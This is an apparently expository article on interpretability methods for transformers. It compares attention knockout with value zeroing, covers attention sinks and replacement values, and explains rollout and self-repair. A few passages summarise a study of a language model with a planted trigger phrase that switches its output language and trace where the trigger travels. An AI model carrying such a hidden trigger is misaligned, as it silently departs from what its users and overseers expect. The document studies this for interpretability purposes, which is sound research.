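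$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(a) - P_{\text{noisy}}(a)$$

Causal tracing restores a vector in a damaged run to test whether its content is enough to bring back the answer. Knockout blocks an edge in an otherwise normal run to test whether the prediction depends on that edge. Geva and colleagues describe this as the difference between where information is *located* and where it *propagates*.

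The two methods can therefore point to different layers without contradicting each other. Suppose the last subject token holds the needed facts about Beats Music by layer 15, but attention doesn't copy them to the last position until layer 30. Restoring the subject's vector at layer 15 could restore the prediction "Apple", while blocking the edge to the last position at layer 15 would have no effect. Causal tracing in GPT-2 showed an early site in the feed-forward networks at the last subject token and a late site in the attention at the last position. The early site fits the enrichment step, and Fierro and colleagues interpret the late one as the extraction step.

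Causal tracing, like knockout, can mislead when information can travel by more than one route, because restoring a vector may be enough to recover the answer even if the model can produce the answer without it in a normal run.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

Later studies have also found the direct route from subject to last position. Endy and colleagues found it in the later middle layers of three sizes of GPT-2, three Llama 3 models and two Mistral models. It also appeared in Mamba, so it does not seem to depend on standard attention. Fierro and colleagues found it in the multilingual models XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, which they tested on English and up to ten other languages.

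The order of the two movements has replicated less consistently. In GPT-2, Endy and colleagues again found that the relation mattered most in very early layers, but in Mamba it mattered mainly in later ones. In XGLM, the non-subject tokens had their largest effect early and remained important until the end. In EuroLLM and mT5, their effect peaked in the early layers and again in the later ones. Fierro and colleagues add that knockout alone cannot trace the path of the relation, because the non-subject tokens also carry other information. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) narrows the non-subject tokens to the words that express the relation, and finds that blocking either those words or the subject did the most damage in layers 10 to 20, for both English and non-English prompts.

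The role of the early feed-forward networks varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* In the GPT models and most Llama models, causal tracing pointed to early feed-forward networks at the last subject token. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had strong effects. But when the researchers restored the subject's vector in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and kept only the most important attention layer in its noisy state, the indirect effect fell by 8 per cent, compared with 84 per cent when they kept a feed-forward network noisy instead.

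Choe and colleagues suspected that information had bypassed the single attention layer, so they set the whole attention output at the last subject token to zero over five layers. The share of subject-related words among the model's top 50 predictions fell substantially. They consider this the more reliable test of attention, but it blocked more layers and measured a different outcome, so the two results are hard to compare directly. It also removed all attention input to the token, not just chosen edges. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) likewise locates recall in both early attention and early feed-forward networks at the subject's tokens, in every language model it covers.

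The account of the extraction step has changed most. Geva and colleagues describe the last position as using the relation to select the right fact. Chughtai and colleagues instead found several mechanisms in Pythia-2.8b whose outputs add up. They split each head's effect on the logits by source token. Some heads draw mainly on the subject and promote facts about it even when the query asks for something else. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head promotes "basketball". Other heads draw mainly on the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the feed-forward networks at the last position also promote answers of the right type. The correct answer gets the highest total because both the subject and the relation contribute to it. The evidence comes from a small, hand-written set of facts, though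 the researchers saw similar mechanisms in GPT-2 and GPT-J.

Fierro and colleagues also found a larger role for feed-forward networks in extraction. In XGLM and EuroLLM, these networks produced the answer in most languages without attention producing it first, although attention still dominated in English. To learn what the last position contributes, they took its vector from an English query and inserted it into a query in another language. The vector encoded both the relation and the language of the answer, which the model then applied to the subject of the second query. This supports the idea that the last position carries a kind of question to the subject, which knockout could not have shown.

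A model can answer correctly without recalling a fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 CounterFact queries that GPT-2 answers correctly. They judged that 510 probably rested on shortcuts, such as guessing that a person with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. For 365, the subject was so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact. They then built separate sets of queries for recall, shortcuts and guesses, and both causal tracing and information flow analysis gave different results for each set. Recall again appeared to depend on the feed-forward networks in the middle layers, while shortcuts and guesses depended more on late feed-forward networks at the last position. The averages from 2023 therefore probably combine several processes.

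The route also changes when the text already contains the answer. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) put a short passage containing the answer before each of the 1,209 queries, as a search-assisted chatbot might. In Llama-2 and Phi-2, blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the question cut the answer's probability by less than 5 per cent, while blocking attention from the last position to the answer in the passage cut it by 20 per cent in Llama-2 and 25 per cent in Phi-2. The models evidently copied much of the answer from the passage, so the three-step account applies only when the fact has to come from their parameters.

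## Why the two interventions can disagree

Value zeroing and attention knockout both keep a source token's content out of the receiving token's new vector in the chosen layer. In this sense, as Geva and colleagues write, value zeroing "effectively results in the same blocking effect" as knockout. But value zeroing leaves the attention weight on the source token in place, where it multiplies a vector of zeros, while knockout redistributes that weight among the remaining source tokens. If the weight was large, the two methods can rank the same tokens in opposite orders.

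### The difference in one head

The following comparison is a derivation from the definitions, not an experimental finding. Value zeroing, as before, gives the head output $z_i^{\text{zero}} = z_i - \alpha_{ij} v_j$. In a knockout, the term $\exp(s_{ij})$ disappears from the softmax's denominator, and every other weight rises by the same factor, $1/(1-\alpha_{ij})$. This rise is called renormalisation. The head's output becomes

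$$z_i^{\text{block}} = \frac{z_i - \alpha_{ij} v_j}{1 - \alpha_{ij}}$$

The two outputs point in the same direction, but the one from attention knockout is longer. It is 1 per cent longer when the blocked weight is 0.01 and 11 per cent longer when the weight is 0.1. At a weight of 0.5 it is twice as long, and at 0.8 it is five times as long. The outputs are therefore nearly the same for source tokens that receive little attention, which includes most tokens in a long text, but differ much more for the few that receive a lot.

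The formulas are easier to compare as changes from the original output. If $\bar{v}$ is the weighted average of the other value vectors, then

$$z_i^{\text{zero}} - z_i = -\alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad z_i^{\text{block}} - z_i = -\alpha_{ij}\,(v_j - \bar{v})$$

Blocking the edge therefore has the same effect on the head's output as keeping all the attention weights and replacing $v_j$ with $\bar{v}$, the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. Value zeroing replaces $v_j$ with zero instead.

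This can make either method miss a token that the other detects. Suppose the receiving token divides its attention equally between two plural nouns with the same value vector. Zeroing one noun's value vector halves the head's output, but blocking attention to that noun changes nothing, because its weight moves to the other noun. This is the compensation that Mohebbi wanted to prevent in the film review, where "liked" could stand in for "great". The objection in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* to methods that change the attention weights therefore applies to knockout too.

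The opposite case is a token with a large weight and a short value vector, such as S in the three-token example. Blocking S makes the softmax raise the weights of A and B fivefold, from 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.75 and 0.25. The table compares the cosine distances at the end of the layer.

| Source token | Weight | Layer output after knockout | Cosine distance, knockout | Cosine distance, value zeroing |
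|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.80 | (0.50, 2.00) | 0.25 | 0.0013 |
| A | 0.15 | (−0.91, 1.24) | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.05 | (−0.60, 1.00) | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The two methods give similar distances for A and B, but for S the knockout distance is nearly 200 times larger. Blocking S turns the layer output by about 41 degrees, although S contributed only 0.08 to one entry of that output. Almost all of the change comes from the amplified contributions of A and B. Knockout therefore ranks S first, with about 95 per cent of the row, while value zeroing ranks it last, with 7 per cent.

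Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Value zeroing measures how much of the vector the layer built came from the content of S, which is very little. Knockout measures how much the vector would have changed if the receiving token had been unable to attend to S and had spread its attention over the other tokens, which is a great deal. A researcher who wants to know where information came from needs value zeroing, because a high knockout score could easily mislead them into thinking that S supplied something important.

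### Several heads

With several heads, each head has its own factor:

$$o_i^{\text{block}} = \sum_h \frac{z_i^h - \alpha_{ij}^h v_j^h}{1 - \alpha_{ij}^h}\, W_O^h$$

The same source token can have a weight of 0.9 in one head and 0.1 in another. Knockout then multiplies the remaining output of the first head by ten and that of the second by only 1.1, so the sum of the two changes direction as well as length. Suppose these heads contribute $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to the attention output, and the source token's value vectors are zero in both, so the token contributes no content. Value zeroing leaves the attention output unchanged. Knockout changes it from $(1, 1)$ to $(10, 1.1)$, which turns it by about 39 degrees.

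### Attention sinks

Weights this large are common because of attention sinks. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gu and colleagues that, in several language models, the first token receives on average more than 30 per cent of the attention in over 90 per cent of heads. Blocking a weight of 0.3 raises each of the others by 43 per cent. Gu and colleagues also found sinks in random sequences of tokens, as *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) recounts, so the first word's meaning does not explain the attention it receives.

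An experiment in *One Token Is Enough* separates the attention a sink receives from the content it passes on. In two diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in the words over several passes, the sinks' value vectors had average lengths of 2.4 and 3.2, compared with 7.6 and 7.8 for other tokens. The researchers then trained a small model with one extra token at the start that all other tokens could attend to. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was 48.9, compared with 35.2 without the token. When they fixed the extra token's value vectors at zero in every layer, the score was still 48.8. Value zeroing would give this token a score of exactly zero, because its value vectors are already zero, yet its presence in training clearly helped. However, the experiment compares separately trained models, so it does not show how blocking the token would affect a model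 that has already been trained.

Sinks don't always have negligible content. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) examines models that handle several kinds of input and argues that the sink's short value vector acts as a shared bias, adding a similar small vector to every token. Rotating the head outputs of other tokens towards that vector improved performance. Consistent with this, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that shrinking the first token's value vector made Llama's predictions worse. Knocking out a sink therefore removes the shared bias and also amplifies the other tokens' contributions, and the total effect does not reveal the size of either change. *BOS Summary* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that steer a model by changing how much attention the sink receives from those that change what the sink carries.

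Zheng and colleagues ran both kinds of intervention on the same tokens in π0.5, a robot-control model that takes in images and an instruction and produces 50 action tokens at a time. Earlier work had called the first and last action tokens sinks because they attract extra attention. Together, the two tokens received 5.4 per cent of the attention on action tokens, modestly more than the 4 per cent an equal division would give them, and their value vectors had ordinary length. Without intervention, the model succeeded in 45.2 per cent of 250 attempts across five simulated kitchen tasks. Masking the two tokens' scores raised the success rate by 3.2 percentage points and zeroing their value vectors raised it by 2.8, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The algebra predicts such agreement, since removing so little weight hardly alters the remaining weights, but the test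 is weak because neither intervention had a clear effect.

The marker at the start of the input did fit the description of a sink, with a high weight and a short value vector. Zeroing its value vector raised the success rate by 13.2 points in one run and 6.0 in another. The sink's content apparently hindered this model, at least on these tasks.

Some models do not need their sinks. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studies the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, where the strongest sink is almost never the first token, and finds that intervening on the sinks does not reduce image quality. Researchers therefore have to measure how much knocking out a sink distorts the final result in each model.

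### The first-position check

Geva and colleagues found a related problem in their fact-recall experiment. Blocking attention from the last position to the first substantially lowered the probability of the answer, whichever word was in the first position, so they repeated the experiment without blocking any attention to the first position.

With the first position left open, the peaks for the subject and non-subject tokens stayed at different layers but shrank. Blocking the subject reduced the probability of the answer by at most 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent before. Blocking the non-subject tokens in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J reduced it by less than 5 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent before. The check supports the paper's conclusion about the order in which information reaches the last position. It also shows that the size of a drop can depend heavily on one token that may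 have nothing to do with the fact.

Renormalisation may explain the special role of the first position, though the paper does not test this. If the first token is a sink, blocking it amplifies everything else that the last position takes in. Another possible explanation is that many queries begin with the subject, so leaving the first position open leaves part of the subject available. The sink's own value vector may also matter. When the researchers blocked every position except the first, the rate of extraction events fell to zero in both models, which suggests that the first token does not supply the answer by itself. Zeroing the first token's value vectors in the same layers, with all weights unchanged, would show how much of the drop comes from lost content.

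A simple precaution is to leave the sink unblocked. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) blocks all source tokens except the first and the current one, so that the model still works in "a relatively reasonable domain". The remaining sink can then absorb most of the freed weight, because the softmax redistributes it in proportion to the existing weights. In a model that processes images and text, *VisiPruner* (2025) removed image sinks with a total weight of 0.053, and the weight on the text sinks rose by 0.051, which left almost none of the freed weight for the tokens with useful content.

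Control knockouts are another precaution. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, asked language models which of two people a festival should choose to speak on a topic such as Feng Shui, with "either" as a third option. They measured how much the presence of the culturally related person shifted the model towards choosing a person rather than "either". They then picked two or three heads per model and blocked the edges through which the words for the related person attend to the topic. This reduced the shift by 9 to 23 per cent across eight models. Blocking the same edges in randomly chosen heads from the same layers barely changed the shift on average, so the disturbance caused by any knockout does not alone explain the result. However, the random heads may have placed less weight on these edges, in which case blocking them also caused less renormalisation.

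In the four models trained to follow instructions, blocking the edges of the unrelated person instead increased the shift by 5 to 6 per cent. Redistribution cannot have strengthened the related person's edges directly, because each receiving token has its own softmax and the freed weight goes only to other edges into the words for the unrelated person. Those words lost their connection to the topic and also took in more from the remaining tokens, and the control does not separate the effects of these two changes.

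### Other ways to remove a source token

Researchers can remove a source token's contribution in several other ways, with different consequences for the remaining weights:

| Intervention on source token $j$ | Head output for token $i$ | Remaining weights |
|---|---|---|
| Set the value vector to zero | $z_i - \alpha_{ij} v_j$ | Unchanged |
| Set the weight to zero after the softmax | $z_i - \alpha_{ij} v_j$ | Unchanged |
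| Set the score to minus infinity | $(z_i - \alpha_{ij} v_j)/(1 - \alpha_{ij})$ | Rise |
| Set the key and value vectors to zero | $c\,(z_i - \alpha_{ij} v_j)$ | Rise or fall |
| Replace the value vector with $r$ | $z_i - \alpha_{ij} v_j + \alpha_{ij} r$ | Unchanged |

Setting an attention weight to zero after the softmax gives the same head output as value zeroing. However, it can target a single receiving token, as knockout does, whereas zeroing a value vector affects every token that attends to it. A researcher can therefore block the same edges with and without renormalisation and attribute any difference in the result to the rescaling.

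Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, compared dropping tokens with and without rescaling the remaining weights in nine decoder-only models. For every head, layer and receiving token, they kept only the source tokens with the highest weights and set the other weights to zero. They then looked for the smallest number of tokens that kept the model's prediction error within a chosen tolerance. Rescaling the retained weights to sum to one could reduce this number substantially, so part of the damage without rescaling came from the lower total weight and not from missing information. Their theoretical analysis includes the extreme case in which all value vectors are identical, where dropping some of them without rescaling loses no distinct information but still shortens the output vector.

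Renormalisation helped in that experiment but causes the problem when someone blocks a sink, probably because the remaining tokens differ. Mudarisov and colleagues kept the tokens with the largest weights, which would include any sink, so rescaling brought the output closer to its usual length. After someone blocks a sink, the same rescaling can make the output many times longer than usual.

Setting both the key and the value vector to zero looks like a more thorough removal but has an odd side effect. A zero key gives a score of zero, and since $\exp(0) = 1$, the token still receives some weight. If $D$ is the original denominator of the softmax, the factor in the table is

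$$c = \frac{D}{D - \exp(s_{ij}) + 1}$$

This is above 1 if the token's original score was positive and below 1 if it was negative. Suppose three tokens have scores of −3, −4 and −5. The third has 9 per cent of the attention weight. Setting its key to zero raises its score to 0 and its weight to 94 per cent, all of which now multiplies a zero value vector. This in effect creates an artificial sink, and the contributions of the other two tokens shrink to about a fourteenth of what they were.

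### Why zero is not a neutral replacement

Value zeroing avoids renormalisation, but it still replaces a vector with zeros, and zero is not a natural resting point for the vectors inside a network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it "an arbitrary value to the model". Suppose the value vectors in a head share a common part $\mu$, their average over many texts, and each token adds its own part $d_j$:

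$$v_j = \mu + d_j$$

Zeroing removes $\alpha_{ij}(\mu + d_j)$. Replacing $v_j$ with the average, $\mu$, removes only $\alpha_{ij} d_j$, the part that distinguishes this token from others. If $\mu$ is long compared with $d_j$, the value zeroing score mostly reflects the attention weight, because zeroing removes a similar vector from every source token. Later parts of the network may also rely on always receiving $\mu$. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the same point about whole components, such as heads, where substituting an average, or a value from another text, deletes the information that varies between texts and preserves what is constant.

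An unusual vector can inflate an effect in two ways. First, it can disrupt the model's processing in general, because the later layers were trained on a certain range of inputs and their output may make little sense outside it. The probability of the correct answer then falls, as would that of any other sensible answer, but the measurement attributes the whole drop to the removed token. Second, the vector can itself act as a signal. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that a zero can be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal to the component that receives it.

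The main alternatives use values that are closer to normal:

- **Mean:** the average vector over many texts, often computed separately for each position.
- **Resampling:** the vector from another, randomly chosen text, with the effect averaged over many such draws.
- **Counterfactual:** the vector from a matched text that differs in one respect, as in value patching.
- **Optimal constant:** a fixed vector chosen so that the model's predictions suffer as little as possible.

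*The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that inserting an average vector is different from resampling, which averages the *effects* of inserting many real vectors. The network is nonlinear, so the two methods can give different results, and an average vector may be unlike anything the model normally produces. *The Hydra Effect* describes resampling as probably the most principled option, because every inserted value occurred naturally.

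Sinks again need separate treatment. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate average for each position over 20,000 samples, but leaves the first position unchanged because the vector there does not depend on the text. A single average over all positions would replace the sink's short vector with a much longer one. By the earlier derivation, knockout does nearly the same thing when it blocks a sink.

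### How much the replacement changes results

Most comparisons of replacement values come from research on circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a particular task. Researchers keep a proposed circuit, replace everything outside it, and check whether the model can still do the task. This alters far more of the model than zeroing one value vector does, so the problems with replacement values are likely to be more severe in circuit research.

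In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the researchers replaced the values on 71 to 95 per cent of the connections between components. With zeros, accuracy fell below 0.4 per cent in all models with at least 410 million parameters. With averages, the models kept an accuracy of 14 to 68 per cent. The choice of replacement also affected the evidence that circuits were specialised. With resampled values, circuits seemed to perform slightly better on the type of input from which the researchers had extracted them, and the difference was significant in every model. The difference vanished with zeros, and with averages it was not significant in any model, so the researchers concluded that it did not reflect real specialisation.

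*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a model needed more of its components to perform well when the rest were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages. A researcher who used zeros would therefore conclude that more of the model takes part in the task. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), however, where models edited strings of symbols, zeros and averages gave closely matching results for operations on two strings but not for operations on one.

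Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared random noise with real words as ways of corrupting a model's input in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied a model with a planted trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. In a form of causal tracing, they corrupted the phrase, restored the original vector at the last position in one layer, and measured how much of the preference for French returned. At layer 3, 1 per cent returned after corruption with noise and 47 per cent after corruption with common English words such as "the" and "of". At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two results differed by at most about three percentage points.

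They attribute the gap at layer 3 to the state of the surrounding tokens. The heads that assemble the trigger work mainly in layers 4 to 7 and need usable vectors at the other trigger positions, but the noise had destroyed those vectors. In six of ten cases they inspected, the noise also made the model produce repeated characters, fragments of code or similar nonsense. The reverse test, inserting a noise-corrupted vector into a normal run, shows the inflation directly. It removed more than 100 per cent of the preference for French at every layer tested, so the vector pushed the model away from French as well as removing the trigger. With ordinary words instead of noise, the figure was about 95 per cent. Both replacements gave the same broad account of where the trigger travels, but different percentages in early layers.

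A realistic replacement can itself harm performance, because it brings in information that is wrong for the current input. Zheng and colleagues also replaced the value vectors of the first and last action tokens with those from another starting situation of the same task, rescaled to the original length. This lowered the robot's success rate by 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on which situation the vectors came from, whereas zeroing the same vectors had not lowered it. Making the same replacement in two action tokens near the start of the sequence, both of which the robot carries out, lowered the success rate by 28.4 points.

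## Following influence across several layers

Zeroing or blocking a source token in one layer shows only what the receiving token receives from it in that layer. The same information may also reach the receiving token in an earlier or later layer, or through a third token. In each case, the measured effect can be close to zero even though the output depends heavily on the source token.

### Relays

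Suppose a two-layer model processes three tokens, A, B and C. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", A could be "pictures", B "of" and C "Martha", the position from which a decoder-only model predicts "do". In layer 1, B attends to A, and B's vector now encodes that the subject is plural. In layer 2, C attends to B and receives this information without ever attending to A.

| Blocked edges | Does A's information reach C? |
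|---|---|
| C from A, in both layers | Yes |
| B from A, in layer 2 | Yes |
| B from A, in layer 1 | No |
| C from B, in layer 2 | No |

Blocking C from A changes nothing, even though C depends on A for the verb. The value-zeroing score for receiver C and source A is also zero in both layers. Blocking B from A in layer 2 has no effect either, but this is because the information had already moved out of A in layer 1.

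Kulumba and colleagues studied a nine-token Latin phrase that triggers a model to switch to French. Attention heads in the early layers move information from the whole phrase into its last token. From layer 28 of 32 onwards, corrupting all of the other eight tokens at once had almost no effect on the model's preference for French, while corrupting the last one removed it. A researcher who tested only the late layers would wrongly conclude that those eight tokens do not matter.

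*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traces how information is relayed from token to token within single words. When a word spans several tokens, the model has to combine them at the last one. The experiment replaced the vectors of the middle tokens with vectors from a run in which this combination had failed. The middle tokens were the same in both runs, so any damage had to come from information they had picked up from other positions. In five-token words, each middle token mattered in only two or three layers, and these were about one layer deeper for each successive token. Replacing the vectors of all the middle tokens together lowered the measure of success by up to 9 per cent in three-token words and 21 per cent in five-token words.

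Attention weights can suggest that some tokens relay information between others, even when an intervention does not confirm it. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) tested the idea that function words, such as "the" and "of", relay information along a text. Raising the attention on these words by 16 to 24 per cent did not produce the predicted improvement in three of four models. In OPT-1.3B, whose attention patterns fitted the idea best, gains at some distances cancelled losses at others. This is evidence against the idea but does not refute it, because function words that already receive enough attention may not relay information any better when they receive more.

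### Rollout

Rollout estimates indirect influence from one-layer scores. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it for attention weights. They treat each weight as the share of information that passes along an edge. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the influence through that path, and adding up all the paths between two tokens gives the total. Matrix multiplication does both at once:

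$$R_\ell = M_\ell R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_1 = M_1$$

Here $M_\ell$ is the matrix for layer $\ell$, with receiving tokens in rows and source tokens in columns, and $R_\ell$ is the estimated influence of the input tokens after that layer. The same calculation works with value-zeroing matrices whose rows sum to one. For the relay, suppose that B's row in layer 1 gives A a share of 0.8 and B itself 0.2, and that C's row in layer 2 gives B and C 0.5 each. With the tokens in the order A, B, C, the product is

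$$
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}
$$

In the bottom row, A now has a share of 0.4 in C, although C's entry for A is zero in both original matrices. The 0.4 is the product of 0.8, for the step from A to B, and 0.5, for the step from B to C.

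This number depends on strong assumptions. All the shares are positive, so rollout can't represent cancellation. If C received a signal of +1 from A through B and −1 from A directly, the net influence would be zero, but rollout would add two positive shares. Rollout also assumes that influences combine linearly and that a token passes on its content in fixed proportions. A may account for 80 per cent of the change in B's vector, while the head that carries information from B to C extracts only the identity of the word "of". No information from A would then reach C, but A's share would still be 0.4.

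Combining layers also requires deciding how to count the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema replace each attention matrix $W$ with $0.5W + 0.5I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so that half of every token's vector counts as carried over from the layer below. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* criticises this equal split as unjustified. The same problem arises with value-zeroing matrices, because their diagonal covers only what a token receives from itself through attention. Averaging both matrices in the example with the identity before multiplying lowers A's share in C from 0.4 to 0.1, and the scores give no basis for choosing between the two results.

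Cosine distance exaggerates the lead of the strongest source tokens, and this exaggeration also compounds from layer to layer. If each of two steps along one path rotates the output by twice the angle of the matching step along another, the ratio between the paths becomes sixteen to one, whereas the angles alone would give four to one.

Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours the start of the text in decoder-only models. The first token can attend only to itself, so any influence that rollout traces back to it stays there. If the second token took 20 per cent from the first and 80 per cent from itself in each of 12 layers, rollout would attribute 93 per cent of the second token's final vector to the first. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to.

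They also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could pass from an input token to a later vector. A single path can carry only as much as its smallest weight, which is 0.5 in the relay. Flow still ignores signs and what the vectors contain. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly describes rollout as a model of propagation through attention, not an exact account of how the vectors change inside the network.

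### Layer windows

Knockout needs no formula for combining layers, because the altered vector passes through the rest of the model, but the experimenter must choose how many layers to block. If the last position can get information about the subject equally well in layers 30, 31 and 32, blocking layer 30 alone may have no effect, because the same information arrives one layer later. Blocking a window of layers that includes all three prevents this.

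Geva and colleagues tested whether their fact-recall results depended on the width of the window by repeating the knockouts in GPT-2 and GPT-J with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. The non-subject tokens still mattered in early layers and the subject in upper ones, with one exception. In GPT-2, blocking the non-subject tokens with single-layer windows caused no significant change, so the researchers would have missed one of their two main findings in that model if they had used only single-layer windows. They suggest that the model processes information about the relation over several layers.

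The drop in probability grew with the width of the window. Geva and colleagues expected this, since a model with more blocked edges is less able to use the context. But each blocked layer also adds its own renormalisation, so some of the growth may come from that disturbance rather than lost information. Wide windows also locate the effect less precisely. A window of 21 layers covers almost half of GPT-2 and three quarters of GPT-J. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks edges in windows of four layers, moved two layers at a time, and also across all layers. It compares the results with controls that block other kinds of edges in the same layers.

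Geva and colleagues list "information leakage" among the limitations of their method, because information may have passed between two positions before the blocked layers. They argue that blocking a range of layers makes this less likely, and that they aimed to find critical edges, which remain critical even if some information leaks. This argument holds for edges whose removal did damage, but when blocking an edge had no effect, leakage could be the reason. Information can also still travel between the two positions through a third token, however many layers are blocked.

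### Blocking every layer and closing relays

If blocking C from attending to A in every layer does not change the output, the output does not require C to read A directly at any depth. Information from A may still reach C through B, so a researcher can test for this relay by also blocking B from attending to A. Blocking C from attending to B instead would close the same route, but it would also cut C off from B's own content, making any change in the output harder to interpret.

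In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied such combined blocks to π0.5, the robot-control model from the sink experiments. Its image and instruction tokens can attend to each other before the action tokens attend to them. The researchers blocked edges in all layers and measured the success rate over 200 attempts at each of several sets of simulated tasks. The table gives the results for two sets, Goal and LIBERO-10.

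| Blocked in all layers | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Action tokens from the instruction | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| Exchange between images and instruction | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Both of these | 10.5 | 71.5 |

On the Goal tasks, the robot did as well as before when the action tokens could not attend to the instruction. Success collapsed when the image tokens could not attend to it either, so the instruction did matter. Information from the instruction probably reaches the action tokens through the image tokens. This route is impossible in OpenVLA, another robot-control model, because its image tokens come before the instruction and tokens can attend only backwards. Blocking OpenVLA's action tokens from attending to the text reduced success to zero in all four sets of tasks.

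On LIBERO-10, blocking the exchange reduced success to zero, but adding a second block raised it to 71.5 per cent. If each block only removed information, the second could not have helped. One possibility is that instruction tokens processed without the images end up with vectors unlike any in training, and that these disrupt the action tokens that read them. With both blocks in place, the action tokens should have no route to the instruction, so the robot can apparently complete most of these tasks from the images alone, even though the first result by itself would have suggested that the exchange was indispensable.

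### Redundancy

Closing every route from A still reveals nothing if another token supplies the same information. Suppose that A and B both indicate that the subject is plural, and that either is enough for the model to choose "do":

| A available | B available | Model's verb |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | do |
| No | Yes | do |
| Yes | No | do |
| No | No | does |

Removing either token alone does not change the prediction, as when a mask replaced "great" in the film review. Only removing both shows that the prediction depends on them.

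Joint removal takes many runs because the number of possible groups grows quickly with the length of the text. A text of 20 tokens has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and 1,048,575 possible groups in all. Testing each group at 48 window positions would take about 50 million runs. Researchers therefore usually choose groups by meaning, such as all the tokens of the subject, but this works only if they already suspect where the duplicate is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) mentions a faster procedure from earlier work on model components: researchers remove the main set first, then test which remaining components matter more than they did before. For tokens, this would take one further run per remaining token, but it would find only the backups for that main set and would miss any that come in interchangeable pairs.

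### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components change their output in response to an intervention and partly compensate for it, whereas redundant sources are already present before the intervention. Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual queries. For each attention layer, they measured the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer. They compared this with how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with outputs from other queries.

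Removing a layer takes away its direct effect and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it, so the top answer's logit should fall by at least the size of the direct effect. For most layers it fell by less. In some cases a later attention layer raised the logit more than it had before the removal. Late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the logit, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that such compensation came from dropout, a training technique that encourages backups by switching off random parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

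Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to single heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and for some tokens the logit rose above its original value.

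Part of the repair needs no other component to take over, because the final normalisation produces it. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector at the last step, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the removal, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

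With an original logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2 per cent change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30 per cent of self-repair. The ratio also depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The ratio exceeded 1 for 91 per cent of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with resampled outputs, and for all of them when it was replaced with zeros.

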